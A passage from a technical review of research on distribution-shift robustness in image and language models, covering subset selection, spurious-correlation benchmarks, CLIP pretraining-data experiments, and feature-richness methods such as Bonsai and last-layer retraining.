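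2. Record whether each model labels each shifted example correctly.
3. Choose a number of examples to select, S, and give every example a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise the quantity below.
5. Calculate the correlation again with models that played no part in the selection.

correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ × (S − total weight)²

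The first term favours examples on which more accurate models do worse. The second keeps the selection close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strictly it does so. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of them to select examples, 20% to choose settings and 20% to compute the final correlations.

For each test set, the table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses models' ranks instead of their scores, so a few extreme models affect it less.

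| Shifted test set | Share selected | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects from a new photo collection (VLCS) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
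| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For a smaller selection of 30,000 X-ray images, or 42% of the set, the correlation was −0.99. On the larger selection, which covers 77% of the set, accuracy tended to fall as in-distribution accuracy rose, so the positive overall relation must come from the remaining 23%. If accuracy on the selected images does not rise, accuracy on the remaining images must rise by more than four points for each point of overall improvement.

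With so many examples to choose from, an optimiser could find a negative correlation by luck. Testing on new models helps rule this out, because a chance pattern among the first models should not recur in others. But many of the new models were closely related to the first ones, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the analysis with no architecture family appearing in both groups. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions held.

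They also compared the selections with random subsets of the same size, which had correlations of 0.79 to 0.99. A third comparison used the examples that models misclassified most often, to check whether OODSelect was simply finding difficult ones. For the X-rays and comments, subsets of the hardest examples had correlations of 0.84 and 0.98. For the VLCS photographs, however, the correlation was −0.23 for the 800 hardest examples and −0.33 for the 800 selected ones, a difference well within sampling error.

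The rank correlations are another reason for caution. They are positive for the sketches and hospital 5, so the reversal there depends on a few models with extreme scores. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their findings, which is right for the X-rays and comments but not for these two test sets.

The researchers held out some models for testing, but no examples. The 77% figure therefore describes the one collection of X-rays they searched, and does not estimate how many patients at another hospital would follow the reversed pattern.

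Wrong labels could also produce a negative correlation without any spurious attribute, because a more accurate model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label and so should score lower on mislabelled examples. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which connect images with text, without training them on these datasets. The correlations among these models on the selected images were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. This is some evidence against the wrong-label explanation, since wrong labels should have lowered the scores of the better vision-language models too. It suggests that the negative correlations among the other models depend on what those models learned from their training data.

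The reversals in OODSelect show that a high correlation for a whole test set can hide groups of examples for which it is misleading. They do not show how many robustness traits there are, because a general tendency to rely on spurious attributes could lower accuracy on every selected subset, or each subset could involve a different attribute. Researchers would need to compare the same models across subsets from several shifts to distinguish these possibilities.

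### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would break the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Benchmark designers want to test whether models rely on spurious attributes, but the shifted data often do not change those attributes in a way that hurts models that do. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a useful test must reverse or sufficiently weaken the relation between the attribute and the label.

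For example, suppose one classifier uses only a bird's shape and is right 85% of the time in any setting. Another uses only the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. If the background still matches in 90% of the shifted pictures, the second classifier is more accurate both in-distribution (95% to 85%) and under the shift (90% to 85%). It becomes less accurate than the first only when the background matches in fewer than 85% of the pictures.

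If several benchmarks contain only mild shifts of this kind, models' scores on them will correlate even if none of the models has the relevant invariances, so the correlations would be poor evidence for a common robustness trait. One objection is that an attribute that keeps predicting the label in most real settings is useful, and a model loses little by relying on it. The OODSelect study's answer is that average accuracy can hide harm to the people or cases for whom the attribute misleads. Researchers who kept only benchmarks without a positive relation would also be choosing their tests by the result. To avoid this, they would have to measure how the attributes change before looking at the models' scores.

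### Disagreement among tests of spurious attributes

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that even benchmarks that target spurious attributes often disagree about which training methods work. They examined 22 methods on eight benchmarks and scored each method by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. In previously published results, scores on Waterbirds agreed only mildly with those on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and correlated negatively with those on NICO++, which shows objects in varied contexts. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second-worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on these two benchmarks (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so a ceiling on one of them does not explain the disagreement.

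The exact ranks are less reliable. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds. With 22 independent methods, a correlation must be at least about 0.42 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero.

To explain the disagreement, Bell and colleagues measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from its spurious attribute. They trained one model in the ordinary way and a second with extra weight on examples from small groups, which discourages reliance on the attribute. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst test group:

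K = log(probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ordinary model)

K is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models explain the same data. A high K means that discouraging reliance on the spurious attribute helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. On NICO++, the reweighted model did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that the spurious attribute is not the main difficulty there and that reducing reliance on it would help little.

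Benchmarks with similar values of K tended to agree more. For Waterbirds, the correlation with another benchmark was about 0.41 lower for each unit of difference in K. A copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds had the same K and the same slope. But the general finding is partly circular, because Bell and colleagues call a benchmark valid only if its agreement with other benchmarks declines as K becomes less similar. They also require that ordinary training fails on some groups and that methods get different scores.

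Choosing a method for a new dataset is a more independent test. For each of eight datasets, Bell and colleagues chose the method that did best on the valid benchmark whose K was closest to the dataset's. Compared with using the method with the best average across all benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy on six datasets and lowered it on two. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, because one loss was 3.6 points.

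K still addresses a weakness of the view that shifts form a few families, because researchers can calculate it before comparing methods instead of inventing families to fit the results. However, the evidence for such families is modest, and some methods did well without any matching. Four of them, including two that only rebalance the training data, had high worst-group accuracy and varied little across benchmarks.

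### Task performance and consistency under rewording

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (February 2026) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with all this disagreement. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, they tested nine language models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They presented every question in 24 versions, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two levels of randomness in the model's output. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

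The tasks in the datasets range from judging film reviews, where models averaged 97%, to answering graduate-level science questions, where they averaged 45%. Differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in the published scores. Most of the 92.4% could therefore arise because models answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones.

Pooling easy and hard tasks cannot produce the whole figure, however. The overall correlation combines a part from differences between datasets and a part from differences between models on the same dataset:

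r = r_between × √(b₁b₂) + r_within × √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂))

Here b₁ and b₂ are the shares of variance in performance and in consistency that lie between datasets. If r_within were zero, performance could explain at most 87% of the variance in consistency, because b₁ is 0.87. Explaining 92.4% requires an r_within of at least about 0.63, even if r_between is 1. So the more accurate models were also more consistent on the same task. But more than half of the within-dataset variation in performance comes from two related models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on the two hardest datasets.

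Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also draw on a benchmark of questions about tables, which measures consistency differently and provides scores for 14 models on each task. On WikiTableQuestions, performance and consistency correlate at 0.98, or 0.73 without the three weakest models. On FinQA, the correlation is −0.11. Most of that difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 4% but had the highest consistency, because a model can be consistently wrong. Without it, the correlation is 0.61.

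The researchers conclude that consistency depends mainly on competence at a particular task, and much less on the model. This would count against both a general robustness trait and a separate invariance to rewording. But the two gpt-oss models are an exception. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, their accuracy differed by about one point, yet the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger model led by 6 points in accuracy and about 40 in consistency. A trait of the model would produce such an advantage on both tasks, but two models are far too few to establish one.

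The 24 versions of a question are also closely related, because they all have the same meaning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that each type of change had only a small average effect on performance, and they suggest that the types are largely interchangeable sources of noise. But small average effects do not show that a model sensitive to one type is also sensitive to the others. They also did not test shifts that change the content of the task.

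## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Comparisons of existing models, such as Taori's, suggest that diverse pretraining data is a common cause of robustness, but models trained on broader data often differ in size and design too. A better test is to change only the pretraining data.

### Scaling up one collection

In 2020, Djolonga and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images in some 21,000 classes, and on subsets as small as 1 million images. They trained for between 112,000 and 1.12 million steps, fine-tuned every network on ordinary ImageNet, and measured its errors on the shifted tests. On most tests, their larger network made 20–30% fewer errors with the full collection and longest training than with the smallest subset and shortest training. The scores on YouTube video frames improved least.

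The researchers combined every data size with every training length to separate their effects. Longer training helped only with enough data. With less than the full collection, training for 1.12 million steps gave lower accuracy than training for 457,000, probably because of overfitting. When the network was large enough, more data alone improved all the scores. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger network cut error by a further 5–20%, and this benefit generally grew with the amount of data.

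The experiment does not separate quantity from diversity, because a larger part of a collection also contains more odd viewpoints, cluttered scenes and poor photographs. Some of the gain also comes from better overall accuracy, although Djolonga and colleagues report that scale improved ImageNet accuracy only marginally by comparison.

Gains on every test at once are what the common-factor view predicts, but broad data could produce them in several ways:

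- The data may contain near-copies of the test images.
- The network may learn a separate invariance from each kind of variation in the data. Drawings would teach it to ignore texture, and photographs from odd angles would teach it to ignore viewpoint.
- Varied data may build one general property, such as a rich set of features, which helps even with kinds of variation that the data lack.

The near-copy and separate-invariance explanations are both versions of the coverage explanation, that broad data help because they contain the test shifts. If robustness is instead one general property, data sources should rank in the same order on every test, and removing one kind of image should not hurt only the tests that contain that kind. Later experiments can test both predictions.

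### The source of CLIP's robustness

The largest gains in robustness came with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It was trained on 400 million captioned images, without ImageNet's labels, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a lighthouse". CLIP models lost only about 6 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, about half the usual drop. CLIP differed from earlier networks in the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training and text at test time, and a contrastive objective, which pulls an image's representation towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

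In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these causes separately. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs, so they could train one network on captions and another on class labels with the same images. They also trained on random subsets of the labelled set, which allows the two methods to be compared at similar ImageNet accuracy.

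| Training on the same photographs | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Class labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Class labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

Interpolating between the two label-trained networks predicts that a label-trained network with 31.5% ImageNet accuracy would score 25.3% on ImageNet-V2, 11.9% on ImageNet-R, 4.1% on sketches and 6.9% on ObjectNet. The caption-trained network scored slightly lower than predicted on the first three tests and about 2 points higher on ObjectNet. Captions therefore gave no general advantage, although a modest one would be hard to detect with scores this low. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised ImageNet accuracy to up to 38.3% but did not add effective robustness.

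Fang and colleagues then did the reverse, keeping web images but removing most of the language. They started with a network that had learned only from the pictures in YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. They fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, which worked for 11% of the images. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same collection reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

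Other possible causes had little effect, which left the choice of images as the remaining explanation. Changing the phrases used at test time raised effective robustness only when it also substantially lowered accuracy, and contrastive training on ImageNet images alone produced little or no effective robustness. The evidence on the number of images came from earlier work, which found that training on a random subset of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

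The experiments show that pretraining on YFCC pictures leads to greater effective robustness than pretraining on ImageNet pictures. The YFCC pictures are described as more diverse, but the experiments did not vary diversity itself. The gain could also occur if YFCC contained more pictures like those in the tests.

### Data sources with different strengths

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each. The best source depended on the test, whereas if one general property explained the gains, a source that produced more of it should have led on every shift. Models trained on images from Shutterstock, a stock-image company, did best on sketches, while RedCaps, which contains images from Reddit, gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. Shutterstock, LAION and Conceptual Captions (the last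 two collected from web pages) led on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources gave the same trend.

One simple explanation for this pattern is that the datasets cover different kinds of images. Shutterstock has many vector illustrations, which resemble sketches, whereas RedCaps draws on selected Reddit forums where people post mostly photographs, like those in ObjectNet.

Mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the models' effective robustness fell between that of models trained on either source alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million images. A mixture of all six sources was less robust on each shift than the best single source for that shift. If training on varied sources produced general robustness, at least some mixtures should have been more robust than every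 source they contained.

A small mathematical model gives the same result. Each source has a direction θ in the space of image features, and a classifier trained on that source points along θ on average. The ordinary test has direction θ₁ and the shifted test θ₂. On the rescaled axes that Miller and colleagues used, all classifiers trained on one source lie on a line through chance accuracy, with slope

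k × (θ₂·θ)/(θ₁·θ)

where k depends only on the two tests. The number of training images and the training method move a classifier along the line but don't change the slope. For a mixture, θ is the average of the sources' directions, weighted by their numbers of images, so the slope must lie between those of the sources.

For example, suppose source A gives a slope of 0.8 on drawings and 0.4 on odd viewpoints, source B gives the reverse, and both match the ordinary test equally well. An equal mixture has a slope of 0.6 on both shifts. At 80% ordinary accuracy, a model trained on either source scores 75% on its better shift and 63% on its worse one, while a model trained on the mixture scores 69% on both. The mixture only averages two separate strengths, but it looks generally robust because it has no weak shift. In a linear model, features from one source cannot help with the other. They could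 in a neural network, but the CLIP models in the experiment showed no sign of this at this scale.

Larger collections also differ in their strengths. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. LAION-200M is LAION-400M without duplicates and very similar images.

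| Training data | ImageNet | Sketches | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 63.4% | 42.3% | 69.2% | 31.4% | 56.0% | 44.1% |
| LAION-400M | 62.9% | 49.4% | 73.5% | 21.6% | 55.1% | 43.9% |
| LAION-200M | 62.1% | 48.6% | 72.6% | 21.7% | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 23.3% | 59.7% | 44.0% |

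Models trained on OpenAI's dataset and on LAION-400M, which are about the same size, have nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. But OpenAI's model leads by 10 points on ImageNet-A, while the LAION model leads by 7 points on sketches and 4 on ImageNet-R. A single general property cannot explain why each model leads on different tests. Both models are far more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet, though, so a general property could explain part of their shared advantage.

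The last row of the table also shows a problem with using effective robustness to measure such models. Adding ImageNet's own training photographs, less than 1% of the total, raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNet-V2, but by only 0.3 on ImageNet-R. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, measured against the baseline that Recht and colleagues fitted, fell from 5.4 points to 3.7, even though the model became more accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. A web-trained model can therefore look robust partly because it has not specialised in ImageNet. This could inflate effective robustness on every shifted test at once, which would look like a common factor. It cannot explain the differences between OpenAI's model and the LAION-400M one, because their ImageNet scores are almost equal.

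The 2026 comparison of satellite-image models fits the same pattern, although those models also differed in design.

### Removing the test shifts from the training data

Coverage first became a serious alternative because Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020 that pretraining on Instagram pictures helped far more on ImageNet-R than pretraining on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-21K's parent project had told its annotators to exclude paintings and drawings. The table shows these results alongside the paper's results on other tests. ResNeXt-101 is the larger of the two networks.

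| Test (error, lower is better) | ResNet-50, before and after ImageNet-21K | ResNeXt-101, before and after Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, 200 classes | 7.9% → 7.0% | 6.2% → 4.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% → 62.8% | 57.5% → 24.2% |
| ImageNet-C (older network AlexNet = 100) | 76.7 → 65.8 | 66.7 → 51.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 97.8% → 88.6% | 89.8% → 54.6% |

If both kinds of pretraining worked only through one common property, the Instagram gain should be larger than the ImageNet-21K gain by roughly the same multiple on every test. It was 1.4 times as large on ImageNet-C and 30 times as large on ImageNet-R. The networks differ, and reducing error by one point is harder on some tests than on others. The ImageNet-21K gain on ImageNet-R, 1.1 points, is also small enough for noise to matter. But even if the true gain were 3 points, the Instagram gain would still be 11 times as large. Pretraining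 on Instagram must have helped with renditions specifically, in addition to any general benefit.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved results on all 15 corruptions, from 4 points for frost, brightness and elastic distortion to 23 for pixelation. These gains may not come only from the pretraining data covering the corruptions, since nobody added corrupted images to the collection, but millions of web images will include some noisy and low-resolution ones. On a separate set of clothing photographs, ImageNet-21K raised the average score under eight changes of size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion from 55.1 to 58.3. The in-distribution score also rose by 3.2 points, from 77.6 to 80.8, so the gap between the two did not narrow.

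Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested coverage directly in 2023 by removing images from LAION. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their representations in a CLIP model, which reflect both content and style. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining LAION data were no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. They then trained a new CLIP model on each reduced collection.

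| Images removed from LAION-200M and ImageNet | Number removed | Sketches | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% | 23.3% | 44.0% |
| Similar to sketches | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% | 23.4% | 45.1% |
| Similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% | 22.2% | 44.4% |

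Near-copies of test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with similar ImageNet accuracy, would score about 14% on sketches. CLIP scored 50.2% when trained on the full collection, and removing the images similar to any of the tests lowered this by 6 points, or about a sixth of the advantage.

Removing sketch-like images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.5 points, as much as removing images similar to ImageNet-R itself, but made little difference to ImageNet-A and none to ObjectNet. The losses were thus mainly on related tests, which fits separate invariances or a few families of shifts. This evidence is weaker because ImageNet-R includes line drawings from the sketch test, so those two tests overlap, and because the researchers removed only about 6% of the images, which may be too few to weaken a general property.

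The reduced collection still contained many drawings. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats. The model could therefore have learned to ignore texture from the cat sketches and applied this to dogs. That would be a real invariance rather than memorisation, but to a style the model had already seen.

To remove the style itself, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine texture was intact. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and ran them on all of LAION-200M. By a strict count, the reduced collection from 2023 still held at least 12 million renditions, whereas ImageNet had about 5,000. The researchers then built LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images,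 and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because in several, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images belonged to the opposite domain.

CLIP models trained only on LAION-Natural did noticeably worse on renditions. The researchers conclude that much of CLIP's success on these tests came from renditions in its training data. The classifiers that selected LAION-Natural's images were set to about 98% precision, so up to about a million of those images may not be natural. Any renditions among them would have made the models look more robust to an unseen style than they were.

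The two removal experiments are compatible. CLIP doesn't need close copies of a test drawing, but it benefits a great deal from having seen drawings, as one would expect if it had learned an invariance to that style from many examples. Mayilvahanan and colleagues go further and write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is too strong as a general claim, because they studied only one pair of domains and found that training on one gave some generalisation to the other. When they mixed the domains in different proportions, effective robustness moved gradually from one to the other, as in Nguyen's mixtures.

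### Gains from data unlike the test

Coverage cannot explain a gain on a shift whose variation is missing from the pretraining data. The best evidence of such gains comes from Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They altered the pretraining data in many ways, fine-tuned standard networks on about 130,000 wildlife photographs, and compared the resulting trend lines. The photographs came from the dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found separate lines for pretrained models and models trained from scratch.

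| Pretraining data | Effective robustness at new camera locations |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ImageNet images | About the same as without pretraining |
| 25,000 ImageNet images | Clearly higher than without pretraining, but lower than with all of ImageNet |
| ImageNet with 232 broad classes instead of 1,000 | Slightly lower than with all classes |
| ImageNet with 5 broad classes | Lower again, but still clearly higher than without pretraining |
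| Four times as many classes, with the total fixed at 60,000 images | No change |
| A third as many subclasses in each class, with the total fixed | No change |
| Only ImageNet's objects, or only its animals | About the same for both |
| Computer-generated fractals | Lower than with natural images, but higher than without pretraining |

The most informative comparison is between pretraining on images of objects and pretraining on images of animals. The animal set gave slightly higher scores but no greater effective robustness. Each set had about 600,000 images, and the later task was to recognise animals, so the animal set should have had the advantage if coverage of content were what mattered. Animals appear in the background of some object photographs, but in a sample relabelled by experts, only 1.1% of images had labels of both kinds. Pretraining on fractals also helped, although they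 have even less in common with wildlife photographs. Pretraining must therefore have given the networks something fairly general, perhaps a wider range of visual features.

Diversity does not seem to be the main cause here. With the number of images held fixed, using more classes or more varied classes made no difference, although even the least varied sets may have been diverse enough. Images generated by a model worked as well as real ones at 150,000 images and slightly worse at 1.2 million, which the researchers attribute to limited variety in the generated scenes.

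Random subsets didn't change effective robustness when they were drawn from the data on which a model learned its task. Ramanujan and colleagues reduced the data for an earlier stage, pretraining, and found that quantity mattered. A network pretrained on only 5,000 images has learned little that is useful for fine-tuning. They also trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION images and tested them without fine-tuning. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 and sketches hardly changed, so the benefit of quantity may level off once a collection is large.

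Pretraining did not make these networks more robust to every shift. DomainNet shows the same kinds of things in photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, quick drawings and infographics. When networks were trained on one style and tested on each of the others, those with and without ImageNet pretraining followed the same line for most pairs of styles. The clear exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. For that pair, merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 removed most or all of the gain from pretraining, although the same change had reduced the gain only slightly on the wildlife photographs. If pretraining acted through one property, merging the classes should have had similar effects on both shifts, unless the property matters much more for one than for the other.

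Pretraining data therefore seem to affect robustness in at least two ways. They can improve general visual features, which help on some shifts even when the data do not resemble the test, and they can make a model invariant to particular kinds of variation they contain. The wildlife results support the general effect. The reversals between data sources and the losses on renditions support the specific effect, which appears to be large on drawings and other renditions. One could compare the two effects directly by replacing every rendition in a web-scale collection with an ordinary photograph, retraining, and measuring accuracy on blur, viewpoint and geography as well as on drawings. If accuracy fell only on drawings, the renditions had made the model invariant to one kind of variation. A drop on all the tests would mean that they had contributed to something general.

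## Experiments on the range of features a model has learned

The general benefit of pretraining in the wildlife experiments may come from feature richness, the number of label-predictive features available to a model. Researchers can test this by adding or removing a network's features while keeping the training data the same.

### Why training discards features

Most layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. Training adjusts both parts, but examples that the network already labels correctly with high confidence change it little. Under the usual training loss, an example's push on the correct label's score is 1 minus the probability that the network already gives that label, so an example at 60% has 40 times the effect of one at 99%. Once the network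 can confidently identify nearly every bird in the training set by its beak alone, further training teaches it little about posture.

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that training also drops features it has already found. Features that add nothing to the others on the training data tend to disappear, and weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, speeds this up. They trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, froze the features, and fitted a new last layer (a linear probe) to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 29.2% on CIFAR-100 with weight decay, and 91.4% and 49.7% without it. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted the probe to CIFAR-10, dropping weight decay raised the probe's accuracy by only 3 points.

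Another experiment joined the features from five snapshots of a single training run. On tasks with few examples, the joined features did about as well as those of five separately trained networks, and much better than the best single snapshot. The network had evidently learned useful features and then lost them during training.

Extra features should help under a shift because some may survive when others fail. If each of three features can identify a bird on its own and has an independent 70% chance of surviving a shift, at least one survives in 97% of shifts, compared with 70% for a model that has only one feature. But the last layer has fixed weights and cannot switch to whichever feature survives. If it works like a majority vote, it succeeds only when at least two survive, which happens in 78% of shifts. The benefit of extra features therefore also depends on how the last layer combines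 them.

### Combining separately trained networks

To build a richer representation, Zhang and Bottou trained several copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and joined their features into one long list. They fitted linear probes to new tasks, including iNaturalist 2018, a large collection of species photographs.

| Source of the features | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
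|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The wide network matched the four separate ones on ImageNet but scored 8 points lower on iNaturalist, so the gain did not come from size. Training the copies jointly as one network also lost much of the gain. One copy then accounted for nearly all of the network's performance, and the copies' accuracies on ImageNet differed by as much as 73 points.

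In these results, the last layer was trained on labelled examples from the new tasks. Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides, is a closer test of distribution shift because its labels stay the same and the networks never train on data from the test hospital. A single network averaged 66.6%. Joining the features of two networks gave 74.3%, and joining 20 gave 76.5%. The standard deviation between repeats fell from 9.8 points to 0.5, so some of the gain may come from averaging out random variation between runs. When Zhang and Bottou trained one network to reproduce the outputs of all 20, it scored 73.2%, keeping two-thirds of the gain without the extra size.

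*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) supports the main result with an independent repeat, in which joined features from separately trained networks again beat those of a larger single network in out-of-distribution linear probing. For images, penalizing similarity between the networks' representations raised accuracy substantially further. For language models, none of the several methods tried for forcing diversity clearly beat using networks that differed only in their random seed.

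More features do not always help, though. Zhang and Bottou note that adding features cannot raise the lowest error a last layer could achieve on a given distribution, since the layer could give the new features a weight of zero. This guarantee does not hold when the last layer is trained on one distribution and tested on another. *DeepfakeGenome* (2026), a paper on tracing the source of deepfakes, reports that adding the features of DINOv2, a strong general-purpose vision model, to those of other models lowered performance. Another model, Effort, gained more from a version of CLIP weakened by shuffling its image patches than from standard CLIP. The proposed explanation is that standard CLIP's features overlapped with Effort's and were biased towards the kinds of data seen in training. If so, the number of features matters less than whether the new ones differ from the old and remain reliable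 on other kinds of data.

### Having a feature and using it

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) separates the two most clearly. Its method, Bonsai, first trains an ordinary network and sorts the training examples into those the network labels correctly and those it gets wrong. It then trains a second network to reduce error on whichever group has the higher error. Copying the first network's features would fail on the misclassified examples, so the second network has to find others. Finally, a single network learns to reproduce the predictions of both, which forces it to represent both sets of features.

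They tested the method on coloured digits much like those that Kaur and colleagues used, where colour predicts the label better than shape in training but misleads at test time. With the Bonsai features frozen, ordinary training of the layers above them gave 35.6% accuracy. Six methods designed for distribution shift gave between 68.4% and 70.4% on the same features, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without colour. The frozen features therefore included shape, but ordinary training relied on colour because it was more predictive in the training data. Most of the six methods did better because they could compare two training sets in which colour was not equally reliable. The researchers chose settings using test accuracy, so the exact figures are optimistic, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of over 30 points.

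On the tissue slides, the features were the limiting factor. Ordinary training on frozen Bonsai features reached 78.2%, and three specialised methods did no better. On frozen features from an ordinary network, the specialised methods reached only 69.6%. A third round of feature discovery lowered the result of ordinary training with Bonsai features to 72.9%. The third network's features were weak, and compressing them into a representation of the same size may have displaced better ones.

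Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that on standard benchmarks too, the main problem can be how a network uses the features it has learned. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features of an ordinarily trained network but replaces its last layer with one fitted to a small set of held-out data in which every combination of label and spurious attribute is equally common.

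| Dataset (spurious attribute) | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

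The features did not change, so all of these gains came from weighting them differently. On CelebA, where blond men make up 1% of the data, the new last layer almost doubled worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, because the spurious attribute is useful when it agrees with the label.

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked directly whether networks had learned about the birds. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group in the usual test, but 94.0% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. A network trained with backgrounds unrelated to the bird scored 94.7% on the same grey images.

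These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which could have supplied the bird features, so a second test used networks without pretraining. Each image showed a 0 or a 1 in its top half and something harder to recognise in its bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and got every example in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed other digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks.

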